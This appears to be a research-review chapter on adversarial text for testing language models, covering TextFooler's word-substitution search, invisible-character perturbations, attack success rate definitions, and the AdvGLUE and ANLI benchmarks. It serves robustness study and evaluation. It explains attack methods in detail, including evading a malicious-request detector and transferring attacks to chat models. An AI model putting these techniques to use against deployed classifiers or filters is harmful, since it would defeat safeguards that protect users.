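# Adversarial Text for Testing Language Models: Earlier Methods and the Limits of Their Coverage

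## What adversarial text is and how it is used to test a language model

Adversarial text is input altered to make a language model err, while the right answer stays the same or changes in a known way. A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and can sort documents, answer questions or write new text. Researchers usually test one on a benchmark, a fixed set of clean questions with known answers, and report its average accuracy. Real users mistype words, choose unusual phrasings and add irrelevant details, and average accuracy on clean text is a poor predictor of how well a model handles such input. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *Brittlebench* (2026) tested models on rewording, typos and spacing changes, and even the largest lost several points of accuracy. Commercial frontier models were about as sensitive to these changes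 as models with public weights.

The change can be very small. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The program correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

### Two conditions

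Write F for the model, x for the original text and x' for the altered one. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require a valid adversarial example to meet two conditions:

F(x') ≠ F(x) and Sim(x', x) ≥ ε

An adversarial text must meet two conditions. It must change the model's answer, and its similarity to the original, scored from 0 to 1, must be at least ε, a minimum the tester picks. Without the second condition, the first would be trivial to meet, since anyone can change the model's label by replacing a bad review with a good one.

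Meeting both conditions does not prove that the model made an error. The model must also have been right about x, so Morris and colleagues start only from inputs that the model gets right. The correct answer must also be the same for both texts, and similarity of meaning does not guarantee that. Morris and colleagues imagine a program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes the correct label. For testing, a perturbation (one defined change to a text, such as a typo or a synonym swap) is therefore meaning-preserving only if it leaves the correct answer to the task unchanged.

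Some perturbations are meant to change the correct answer. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, describe an English-to-German translation model that correctly translated "Save me it's over 100°F". When 100 was changed to 102, the German output gave the temperature as 22°C. The tester can recognise the failure because they know exactly how the translation should have changed.

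### Why text has no invisible change

Researchers first studied adversarial examples mostly in images, where a program can shift the colour of every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice. Text can't be changed this gradually, because nothing lies between "film" and "films". In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) says the main difficulty is that text is discrete and an altered text must keep the meaning of the original.

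Testers therefore need limits other than invisibility on how they alter a text. Morris and colleagues sort these into four kinds: limits on change of meaning, on grammatical errors, on the number of altered characters, and on how suspicious the result looks to a reader. A text can meet one limit and violate another. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" is grammatical and close to Shakespeare's spelling but changes his meaning, while "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. Which limits make sense depends on the situation the test imitates. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but a hurried customer typing on a phone does not.

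*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the second condition as a budget, d(x, x') ≤ ε, where d is a distance between the texts and ε is the limit. A robustness figure applies only to the d and ε used to measure it, and the choice of d matters as much as the choice of ε. A faithful paraphrase is a huge change if d counts edited characters, but a small one if d compares numerical representations of meaning. Another model has to supply those representations, and different models disagree about how close two texts are, especially in specialised fields.

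Readers can usually see changes to a text, except when the changes are to the codes that computers use to store characters. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues inserted characters that screens do not display, or swapped letters for look-alikes with different codes, so that a person saw the same sentence while the model received a different one. One such change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable systems, and three could functionally break most of them.

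### Choosing the perturbation

Perturbations change characters, words or whole sentences. A tester can delete or swap letters, put spaces inside words or replace letters with digits, so that "apple" becomes "4ppl3". Word changes include synonym swaps and random insertions, and sentence changes include adding, removing or replacing a sentence. Testers can use the same label for different operations. For example, "typo" may mean hitting a neighbouring key to one team and transposing two letters to another, so their results are not directly comparable. *perturber* (2026) addresses this problem with a shared catalogue of 68 named perturbations in 11 families.

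A tester also has to decide which changes to try. A sentence of 20 words with five usable synonyms for each has 6²⁰ variants, about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to try them all. One approach is to search with a program that tries candidate changes on the model, keeps those that push it furthest towards a wrong answer, and continues until the answer changes or the candidates run out. The other is to choose changes at random, without regard to how the model responds, and average the results over many draws. Researchers often call the altered text adversarial in both cases, but the two approaches measure different things.

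Search looks for the worst case. It needs only one failure per input, so a model that handles nearly every variant of a sentence can still fail the test. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because it has examined only a small fraction of the variants and a better search might succeed. Random draws estimate the typical case, which is closer to what ordinary users will meet. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study the typical case as a subject of its own in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. They drew 200 perturbations of each example, including keyboard typos and changes of prompt format, and found that random perturbation sometimes even improved performance. A search for failures would never report such cases. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares word-piece substitutions chosen by a search with random substitutions at the same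 positions, which separates the effect of the replacement from the effect of its position.

How well a search works depends on what the tester can see of the model. In a white-box attack, the tester has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The tester can then compute gradients, which estimate how much each small change to the input would increase the model's error. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into those that need a confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and those that need only the answer. A tester with scores can see that a synonym has lowered the model's confidence from 95% to 70% and build on that change, while a tester with only answers sees no difference until the answer changes.

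A jailbreak is text that people write to make a model produce content it should refuse. It is a different kind of test because the text does not have to stay close to an original to succeed. As *Position* (2025) explains, harmful output counts as a failure whatever the input.

### What counts as a failure

For a classification task, whose output is one of a fixed set of labels, the first condition is simple to check because the tester only has to see whether the label changed. An open-ended task, such as summarization, has many acceptable outputs. Two good summaries of the same article can have almost no sentences in common, so F(x') ≠ F(x) will almost always hold and means very little. The tester has to measure how different the two outputs are and decide how much difference to tolerate. This adds a second similarity score and a second threshold to the test, each with its own errors.

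A test can also look for different kinds of failure. Software engineers use the term quality attribute for a property of a system's behaviour other than its average accuracy. Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, select four that a tester can check from a language model's outputs and response times alone:

- Robustness is how far answers stay correct or stable when the tester perturbs the input.
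- Fairness, in this narrow sense, means that the output stays the same when only the group a person belongs to changes, for example their gender or age.
- Non-determinism is the variation in a model's outputs when it receives exactly the same input several times.
- Efficiency is the time a model takes to respond. A tester can check whether a perturbed input takes much longer than the original.

All four definitions compare outputs or running times with each other, and none of them depends on whether an answer is true, so a model that treats every group equally badly passes the fairness test.

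However, comparison has the large advantage that nobody has to know the right answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. You may not know the square of a long number, but you know that the number and its negative have the same square, so a program that gives two different results has a fault. A rule like this, which links the outputs for two or more related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed testing software with such rules in 1998.

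Hyun and colleagues apply the idea to a customer review that reads "Nothing - All good for purpose." Under the relation, deleting a few characters should not change the model's judgement of the sentiment. Their program turned the review into "Nohin! All od fr purpe", and the output changed from positive to negative, which violates the relation. The tester needed no label for the review and can apply the same relation to thousands of others.

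The requirement that the answer stay the same whenever the meaning does is a metamorphic relation, and an adversarial example is a case that violates it. Adversarial testing therefore shares the weaknesses of metamorphic testing. A model that labels every review positive would satisfy the relation. A violation may also come from the perturbation, since some human readers would struggle to say what "Nohin! All od fr purpe" expresses.

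### Two meanings of "attack success rate"

Most papers on adversarial text summarize their results with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model fails, but they define an attempt differently. Morris and colleagues treat each input as one attempt, which succeeds if the search finds any perturbation that works, however many it tries. Hyun and colleagues treat each run, meaning one relation applied to one input, as an attempt. In their example, a tester applies 10 relations to 100 inputs, which makes 1,000 runs, and finds 200 violations, so the ASR is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

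Suppose we treat those ten relations as ten attempts on each input and count in both ways. The second figure depends entirely on how the 200 violations are spread:

| Spread of the 200 violations | Share of runs (Hyun and colleagues) | Share of inputs (Morris and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on each of 20 inputs | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 on each of 50 inputs | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 on each of 100 inputs | 0.2 | 1.0 |

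The same model, with the same number of failures, can therefore have a failure rate of 20% or 100%. If each of the ten runs per input failed independently with a probability of 0.2, we would expect about 89% of inputs (1 − 0.8¹⁰) to have at least one failure.

More attempts widen the gap between the two rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from jailbreak research, where the same ambiguity exists. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Trying more perturbations can raise the rate counted by input but never lower it, whereas it can lower the rate counted by run. For example, adding an eleventh relation that never causes a failure would reduce the 0.2 to 0.18.

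The two counts also start from different sets of inputs. Morris and colleagues exclude inputs that the model gets wrong before any perturbation. Hyun and colleagues use unlabelled text, so they cannot identify those inputs, and their rate measures inconsistency more than error. Both counts are valid, but a rate of 0.2 in one paper and 0.9 in another does not show that the second model is weaker or the second attack stronger.

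### The charge of 2023

In December 2023, Hyun and colleagues criticised existing work on adversarial text, citing ten earlier papers. They argued that the methods covered few quality attributes and few tasks, and were hard to extend to new uses because each generated only one type of perturbation. They also said that researchers had judged the methods only by attack success rate, ignoring the quality of the altered text.

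A method that scrambles its input beyond recognition will make almost any model fail, but those failures are not evidence about the model's robustness. A method can therefore get a high success rate from bad perturbations. In experiments by Hyun and colleagues, for example, one attempt at rewriting turned "Atlan Jayne will leave Qantas tomorrow" into "Atlhn Jaycezwqil jqave Qnotas aorytou".

They offered METAL, a single set of test templates for four qualities and six tasks, as the remedy. That gave them a reason to describe earlier work as narrow, and their summary may contain errors because it covers ten papers in a few sentences. Is their description fair to the papers they name? If a method was used only for its original task, what prevented its use on others?

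## TextFooler: swapping words until a classifier changes its answer

TextFooler is a program that replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Jin and colleagues released it in 2019, and researchers were still using it to test new systems in 2026. Its most important target was BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Developers train BERT further on labelled examples so that it can classify texts, for instance as positive or negative reviews.

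The attack is black-box, but it needs a confidence score for every text it submits, because those scores steer the whole search.

### How the search works

The program first works out which words matter most to the model. Write F_Y(X) for the model's confidence in the correct label Y when it reads text X. The program deletes one word w, submits the shortened text and records how far the confidence falls:

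I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If deleting a word lowers the confidence from 90% to 60%, the word has an importance of 0.3. Sometimes a deletion is enough to change the label, say to Z. The program then adds the rise in confidence in the new label:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)]

When there are only two labels, their confidences sum to 1, so the second bracket equals the first and the word's importance is twice the first bracket. The program then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranked list, because replacing them would usually make the sentence ungrammatical.

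TextFooler then takes the remaining words in order of importance and looks for replacements in a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. Ordinary embeddings are based on the contexts in which words occur, so they tend to put "good" close to "bad", since both appear in the same kinds of sentences. Jin and colleagues therefore used a table that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. For each word, the program selects up to 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

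TextFooler then keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. It uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers, to compare the text before and after each swap, and discards any candidate that changes the passage too much.

The program submits a version of the text for each remaining candidate. If any versions change the label, it keeps whichever of them is most similar to the original text and stops. If none do, it keeps the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. If no swap lowers the confidence, it leaves the word alone. The attack fails if the words run out before the label changes. The search is greedy, meaning it never revises an earlier choice. This saves many queries but can miss combinations that would have worked.

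### One review, worked through

Morris and colleagues published ten randomly chosen attempts against a BERT model that labels film reviews. One 16-word review tells readers to stay away if religious films are not their "bailiwick", then adds, "otherwise, this could be a passable date film." BERT labelled it negative with 99.1% confidence.

TextFooler submits 16 shortened versions of the review, each missing one word, and ranks the words. It skips seven words, including "if", "this" and "could", because they are on its list of stop words, which leaves "religious", "films", "bailiwick", "stay", "away", "be", "passable", "date" and "film". One permitted replacement for "passable" was "presentable". After that swap, BERT labelled the review positive with 86.6% confidence, and the search ended. No other word had changed, so either "passable" ranked first or no permitted swap for the words above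 it had lowered BERT's confidence in its original label.

The search could have used at most 467 queries on this review: one for the original, 16 for the deletions and 50 for each of the nine words. Trying every combination of replacements would have taken 51⁹ queries, about 2.3 quadrillion.

"Presentable" is an odd word for a film, but the reviewer's advice is much the same as before, so the new label looks like an error. In another of the ten attempts, TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just" in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. This change is harder to call an error, because "just memorable" is close to the opposite of "hardly memorable", and a model that distinguished the two phrases would also have become more positive. TextFooler counts both attempts as successes.

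### The paper and the code

Jin and colleagues say TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the old word and the new one, but Morris and colleagues put the minimum at 0.5. According to a comment in the source code of TextAttack, a toolkit that reimplements published attacks, the TextFooler paper claims 0.7 but the released code and some empirical results show 0.5. The figure to use when interpreting TextFooler's results is therefore 0.5.

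The TextAttack developers also found a mistake in the sentence filter that made it stricter than intended. The intended rule, 1 − θ/π ≥ 0.5, allows any angle θ up to 90 degrees between the two sentences' lists of numbers. The released code omits the division by π, so the rule becomes 1 − θ ≥ 0.5 and allows only angles up to about 29 degrees.

The filter compares each new version of the text with the previous one, not with the original. This makes it much weaker, because a text can drift a little further with every swap and still pass each time. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) kept the same thresholds but compared every version with the original. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on a set of news articles and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

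The part-of-speech filter is also looser than the description suggests, since the code lets nouns and verbs replace each other. That probably explains one of the errors that Jin and colleagues list, in which "is biking" becomes "is motorcycle".

### What Jin and colleagues found

Jin and colleagues attacked models on seven datasets, with 1,000 test examples from each. Five are classification sets: AG News (sorting articles by topic), a set of real and fake news, single-sentence film reviews (MR), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews. The other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, test entailment. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. These are the results for BERT:

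| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Similarity score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 0.65 | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.86 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 0.74 | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 0.57 | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 0.76 | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 0.45 | 60 |
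| MultiNLI (matched) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 0.57 | 78 |

BERT was more robust than two older kinds of neural network on the five classification sets, but its accuracy still fell below 20% on all five. TextFooler changed BERT's answer on 85% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had first labelled correctly.

The share of words changed matters as much as the accuracy. An IMDB review averages 215 words, so changing 6.1% of them means replacing about 13, which a reader might well miss. An AG News item averages 43 words, and TextFooler replaced more than one in five of them, which is hard to call a small change.

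The ranking step was essential. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% with the ranking. The sentence filter had a much smaller effect. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. The change on SNLI may be small partly because its sentences average eight words, and in TextAttack's version of the method the filter skips texts shorter than 15 words.

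Jin and colleagues report accuracy, similarity, words changed and queries, along with ratings by native English speakers. Hyun, Guo and Babar's 2023 criticism that researchers had judged such methods only by how often they succeeded therefore doesn't apply to this paper. The judges rated the grammar of altered MR sentences 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. They gave the original and altered sentences the same label in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the similarity of the two sentences 0.91 on average for MR and 0.86 for SNLI.

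Still, these ratings cover only 100 examples from each of two datasets, and the MR examples came from an attack on one of the older networks. Nobody rated the AG News texts, where the attack on BERT changed the most words.

Jin and colleagues also suggested that TextFooler could improve models. They added its outputs to BERT's training data, and accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random starting points per training set and found no significant change in robustness. They suspected that the original result came from a single training run.

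### Related attacks

TextFooler belongs to a family of attacks that differ mainly in what they change and where the replacements come from. HotFlip (Ebrahimi et al., 2017) is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to change. The genetic attack (Alzantot et al., 2018) uses the same adjusted embedding as TextFooler, but it keeps a population of altered texts and improves them over many rounds. PWWS (Ren et al., 2019) takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and has no further check on meaning. BERT-Attack (Li et al., 2020) uses BERT to generate 48 possible replacements for a word and can change up to 40% of a text. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also uses BERT to generate replacements but has a much stricter sentence filter. SemAttack (2022) draws on several sources of replacements, including typos and WordNet.

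Comparing success rates across attacks is risky, because a new attack often changes both the search method and the limits on what the search may do. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. Morris and colleagues then ran both searches under identical limits on 1,000 MR reviews. The genetic search succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and by 12.0% to 10.6% under stricter ones, although it needed more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser limits, which required a word similarity of only 0.5, compared with 0.75 in the original genetic attack.

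### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Morris and colleagues suspected that the favourable human ratings were partly due to the question raters were asked. People tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the differing words reverse the meaning. The researchers therefore highlighted the changes and asked ten people per pair whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered version than in the original for half of TextFooler's texts.

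They then tightened TextFooler's limits until people did agree, raising the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98, and added the grammar checker as a filter. Average ratings for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB and 4.18 on MR, with Yelp just short of the bar at 3.94. Success rates fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Across five datasets, they fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the others, success on IMDB went back up to 87.1%. The difference between the 0.7 in the paper and the 0.5 in the code therefore matters, because success depends heavily on this limit.

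Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers 100 individual word swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, with some surrounding text. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that each swap preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 24% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% | 13% |
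| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 3% |

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap is acceptable. If a share q of swaps is acceptable, an attack with i swaps has a roughly qⁱ chance of being valid. With q at 0.24, an attack with three swaps has a chance of 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Averaging over the number of swaps each attack made, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks are valid, and about 1% of BAE's.

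That estimate treats the swaps as independent and, more importantly, its standard is too strict for testing a classifier. Such a test only needs the correct label to stay the same, and a long negative review with one badly chosen word is still negative. Jin and colleagues' judges gave 92% of the altered MR sentences the same label as the originals, although many of those sentences must have contained doubtful swaps. The 4% therefore probably understates the share of attacks that expose a real model error, perhaps by a lot, but it does undermine the claim that these programs replace words with synonyms.

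Chiang and Lee (2022) tested that claim in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* A word often has several senses, each with its own synonyms. For "recommend" in the review "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the relevant sense and "urge" and "advocate" under another. PWWS draws replacements from every sense. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT model for AG News, containing 26,600 swapped words. Only 5,398 of the replacements, about 20%, were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75% were synonyms in a wrong sense, such as "cosmos" for "world" in "around the world".

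TextFooler's embedding did worse on this measure. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. WordNet records no relation between the word and about 27 of the 30. WordNet is a strict standard because it leaves out many loose equivalents that a reader would accept, and Chiang and Lee did not have people rate the unlisted words. But their result is consistent with the low human ratings and with a comparison in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), where people who chose the replacements themselves picked words closer in meaning than those of every automated attack except the genetic one.

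Chiang and Lee found that the filters meant to catch bad candidates mostly fail. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave nearly the same similarity score whether they replaced words with synonyms or with opposites. The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues had used was also unreliable. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported 0.97 errors. Raising the threshold for word similarity also favours different forms of the same word over true synonyms. For example, the stricter version of TextFooler swapped "film" for "films" in the review that recommends the Philip Glass soundtrack.

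### Better filters find more valid attacks

If the filters are this poor, the very low success rates under strict limits are also suspect, because a strict filter that can't tell a synonym from an opposite will reject good swaps along with bad ones. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) make this argument in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* and offer a replacement for the sentence encoder.

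Their encoder averages the internal representations of seven small classifiers, each trained on labelled data such as review sentiment, emotions or entailment. A sentiment classifier has to distinguish "good" from "bad", so it represents them differently. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, while the new encoder gives them 0.63.

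Herel and colleagues measured the "real attack success rate", which counts an attack only if human annotators also judge that the original and altered texts mean the same thing. On film reviews, TextFooler with the usual encoder changed the model's answer 96.4% of the time, but the real rate was 41.5%. With the new encoder, it changed the answer 89.0% of the time, and the real rate rose to 61.4%. On Yelp reviews, the new encoder raised the real rate from 7.2% to 36.7%. Under the strict limits of Morris and colleagues, it raised the success rate before human checking on film reviews from 0.3% to 12.6%, and annotators judged that nearly all of those attacks preserved the meaning.

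So valid attacks exist in fair numbers, and the weak filters had hidden some of them. The size of the improvement is less certain. Each real rate is based on at most 100 rated texts, the annotators were told to ignore typos and grammatical slips, and an average score of 2.5 out of 4 was enough to pass. The encoder also has an advantage on sentiment data, and on Yelp reviews in particular, because it includes classifiers trained on them. Still, it also raised the real rate from 27.0% to 45.9% on hateful tweets and from 20.4% to 30.7% on offensive tweets. Whether it would help on other kinds of text, such as legal or medical text, is unknown, and someone would first have to find suitable labelled data.

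For film reviews, these experiments indicate that the models are far less vulnerable to TextFooler than a 90% success rate suggests. They are still not safe if around half of the attempts can produce a text that people accept as equivalent but the model misclassifies.

### Use on newer models

Researchers still use word-substitution attacks as standard tests. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which studies a method for detecting altered text, tests it against TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and the stricter version of TextFooler. Word substitutions are a practical choice because spell-checkers can often filter out typos but don't catch wrong words that are spelled correctly.

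Researchers have also applied these attacks to kinds of text where the idea of a synonym barely applies. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests and reports that TextFooler had the lowest success rate of the attacks tried on it. The study also notes that similarity scores cannot guarantee that an altered request is still valid or harmful. If a swap disables the malicious request, the detector is right to let it through.

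TextFooler needs many queries, which makes it harder to use outside the laboratory, where a service may limit or monitor them. When Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) allowed it 100 queries per text in *SEP-Attack*, its success rate against BERT was 7.1% on IMDB and 18.8% on AG News. The low rate on IMDB is expected, because Jin and colleagues had needed 1,134 queries on average there. It reflects the query limit and is not evidence that BERT models have become more robust.

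Another way to save queries is to attack one model and try the resulting texts on another. This also avoids one obstacle to using TextFooler beyond classifiers, which is that many chat systems don't provide confidence scores. But the texts often fail to transfer. In the original experiments, BERT still correctly classified about 88% or more of the IMDB reviews that had fooled one of the older networks. Liu and colleagues ran TextFooler on a group of small classifiers and tried the resulting texts on three chat models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. The texts changed between 9% and 17% of the models' answers on news topics and Yelp reviews. Liu and colleagues' own method, which searches more thoroughly on the small classifiers before it queries the target, changed 32% to 73%. They measure performance by attack success rate, so the complaint of Hyun and colleagues applies more to this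 2026 paper than to the 2019 TextFooler paper.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, used the same approach on a harder task, predicting people's preference between two long answers to a question. They attacked a classifier built on ModernBERT, a more recent relative of BERT that accepts much longer texts. TextFooler changed its prediction on 15.6% of test items, and DeepWordBug, a 2018 attack that misspells important words, changed it on 25%. These rates are lower than those of 2019, but the classifier was right only about 65% of the time before the attacks. If the rates cover all test items, they correspond to roughly 24% and 38% of the items it originally got right.

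Jahan and colleagues then gave the altered texts to GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI. Its accuracy started at 69.4% and fell by 2.6% (about 2 percentage points) with TextFooler's texts and by 10.7% (about 7 points) with DeepWordBug's. They conclude that leading models are more vulnerable to misspellings than to synonyms. DeepWordBug had succeeded on 1.6 times as many items as TextFooler, which would not by itself explain a drop four times as large. But the correct answer in this task is whatever people prefer, and people may well prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, so human readers might agree with some of GPT-4o's changed verdicts.

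## AdvGLUE and PromptAttack: adversarial sentences for standard language tasks

A TextFooler search must be rerun for every model, and most testers never check whether the original labels still fit the altered texts. A team can deal with both problems by running the attacks once, having people discard the bad texts, and publishing the rest as a fixed test. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* to create AdvGLUE, a test set based on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks that had become a standard benchmark.

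### Building AdvGLUE

AdvGLUE covers five GLUE tasks, all of them classification:

- SST-2: is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- QQP: do two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing?
- MNLI and RTE: does one sentence follow from another?
- QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question?

AdvGLUE leaves out CoLA, a task in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, because it had no well-defined automatic attack. A typo or a clumsy synonym can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, which changes the correct answer.

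Wang, Xu and colleagues started from GLUE's public development sets, took 1,000 examples from each of the larger tasks, and drew on 14 methods:

| Kind of change | Methods | Tasks | Items in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps and typos | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, SememePSO, CompAttack | All five | 2,546 |
| New sentence structure | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | All five | 672 |
| Distracting additions | StressTest, CheckList | All except QQP | 1,013 |
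| Examples from people or hand-made templates | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | CheckList on SST-2, QQP and QNLI; StressTest and ANLI on MNLI; AdvSQuAD on QNLI | 747 |

TextBugger misspells important words, turning "foolish" into "fo01ish", for example. SememePSO replaces words with others from HowNet, a database of word meanings. CompAttack is a white-box attack that combines several kinds of word change. The distracting additions are random web addresses and user names, or empty phrases such as "and true is true". The team kept them out of QQP because they might affect whether two questions mean the same thing.

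The automatic attacks searched for failures in three models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models working together. A text that fooled one model also had to fool the other two. At most 15% of its words could differ from the original. If the sentence had been restructured, its meaning instead had to score among the closest to the original. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining text, and the team kept it only if at least four chose the original label. Workers qualified by labelling at least 17 of 20 practice examples correctly.

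### Nine in ten rejected, but mostly by machine

The paper's abstract states that around 90% of the adversarial examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators too. The total is right, but the explanation does not fit the figures in the paper's own appendix. These are the averages for the five word-level attacks:

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Changed too many words | Human rejections | Kept | Human rejections as a share of texts people saw |
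|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

People rejected only 10 to 14 of every 100 texts. The automatic filters removed most of the others, usually because a text fooled BERT but not RoBERTa, or the reverse, though such a text may still be valid.

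The last column is a better guide to how often these attacks spoil a text, and people still rejected more than half of the texts they saw. This figure is biased by an amount that is hard to estimate. If an attack changes the correct answer, good models will all change their answers too, and the first filter will count them all as fooled. That filter therefore lets spoiled texts through more easily than valid ones, which raises the rejection rate. The limit on changed words lowers the rate, because it removes the most heavily damaged texts before anyone reads them.

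The rejection rate also depends on the attack. On SST-2, people rejected 63% of the TextFooler texts they saw but only 22% of the TextBugger texts. Readers can still understand a word with a typo in it, whereas a false synonym changes what the sentence means. Filtering cut TextFooler's success rate on this task from 95.4% to 9.0%.

Some doubtful items remained in the benchmark. In one QQP example, "influenced" became "infected", so the question asks which people you have never met "infected your life the most". The official label still treats it as equivalent to a question about influence. Crowd workers never checked about 35% of the test set, made up of examples with distracting text added and examples written by people or generated from templates, because the team considered these valid by construction or already checked.

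### Scores in 2021

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained the leading models of the time on ordinary GLUE data and tested them on both sets:

| Model | Average GLUE score | Average AdvGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

Training methods designed for robustness helped little. One of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's score from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3.

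The automatic part of AdvGLUE contains only texts that had already fooled three models other than DeBERTa. It therefore can't show how common such texts are, and DeBERTa's score of 60.9 does not mean that attacks on it succeed 39% of the time. This selection also partly explains the low scores of BERT and RoBERTa, even though the team tested freshly trained copies. The scores of the other four models are better evidence, because they show that models with different designs and training share many of the same weaknesses.

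### ANLI: people write the hard examples

The items from ANLI were among the hardest in AdvGLUE. Each of the 193 items has three possible labels, so guessing would get about 33% right, but no model in the study reached 30%.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used human writers instead of an attack program. Each writer received a short passage and a target label, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left with the crowd chanting its name. The writer stated that the crowd "believed they knew the name of the goose". This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it neutral. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people then checked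 the label of every statement that the model had misclassified.

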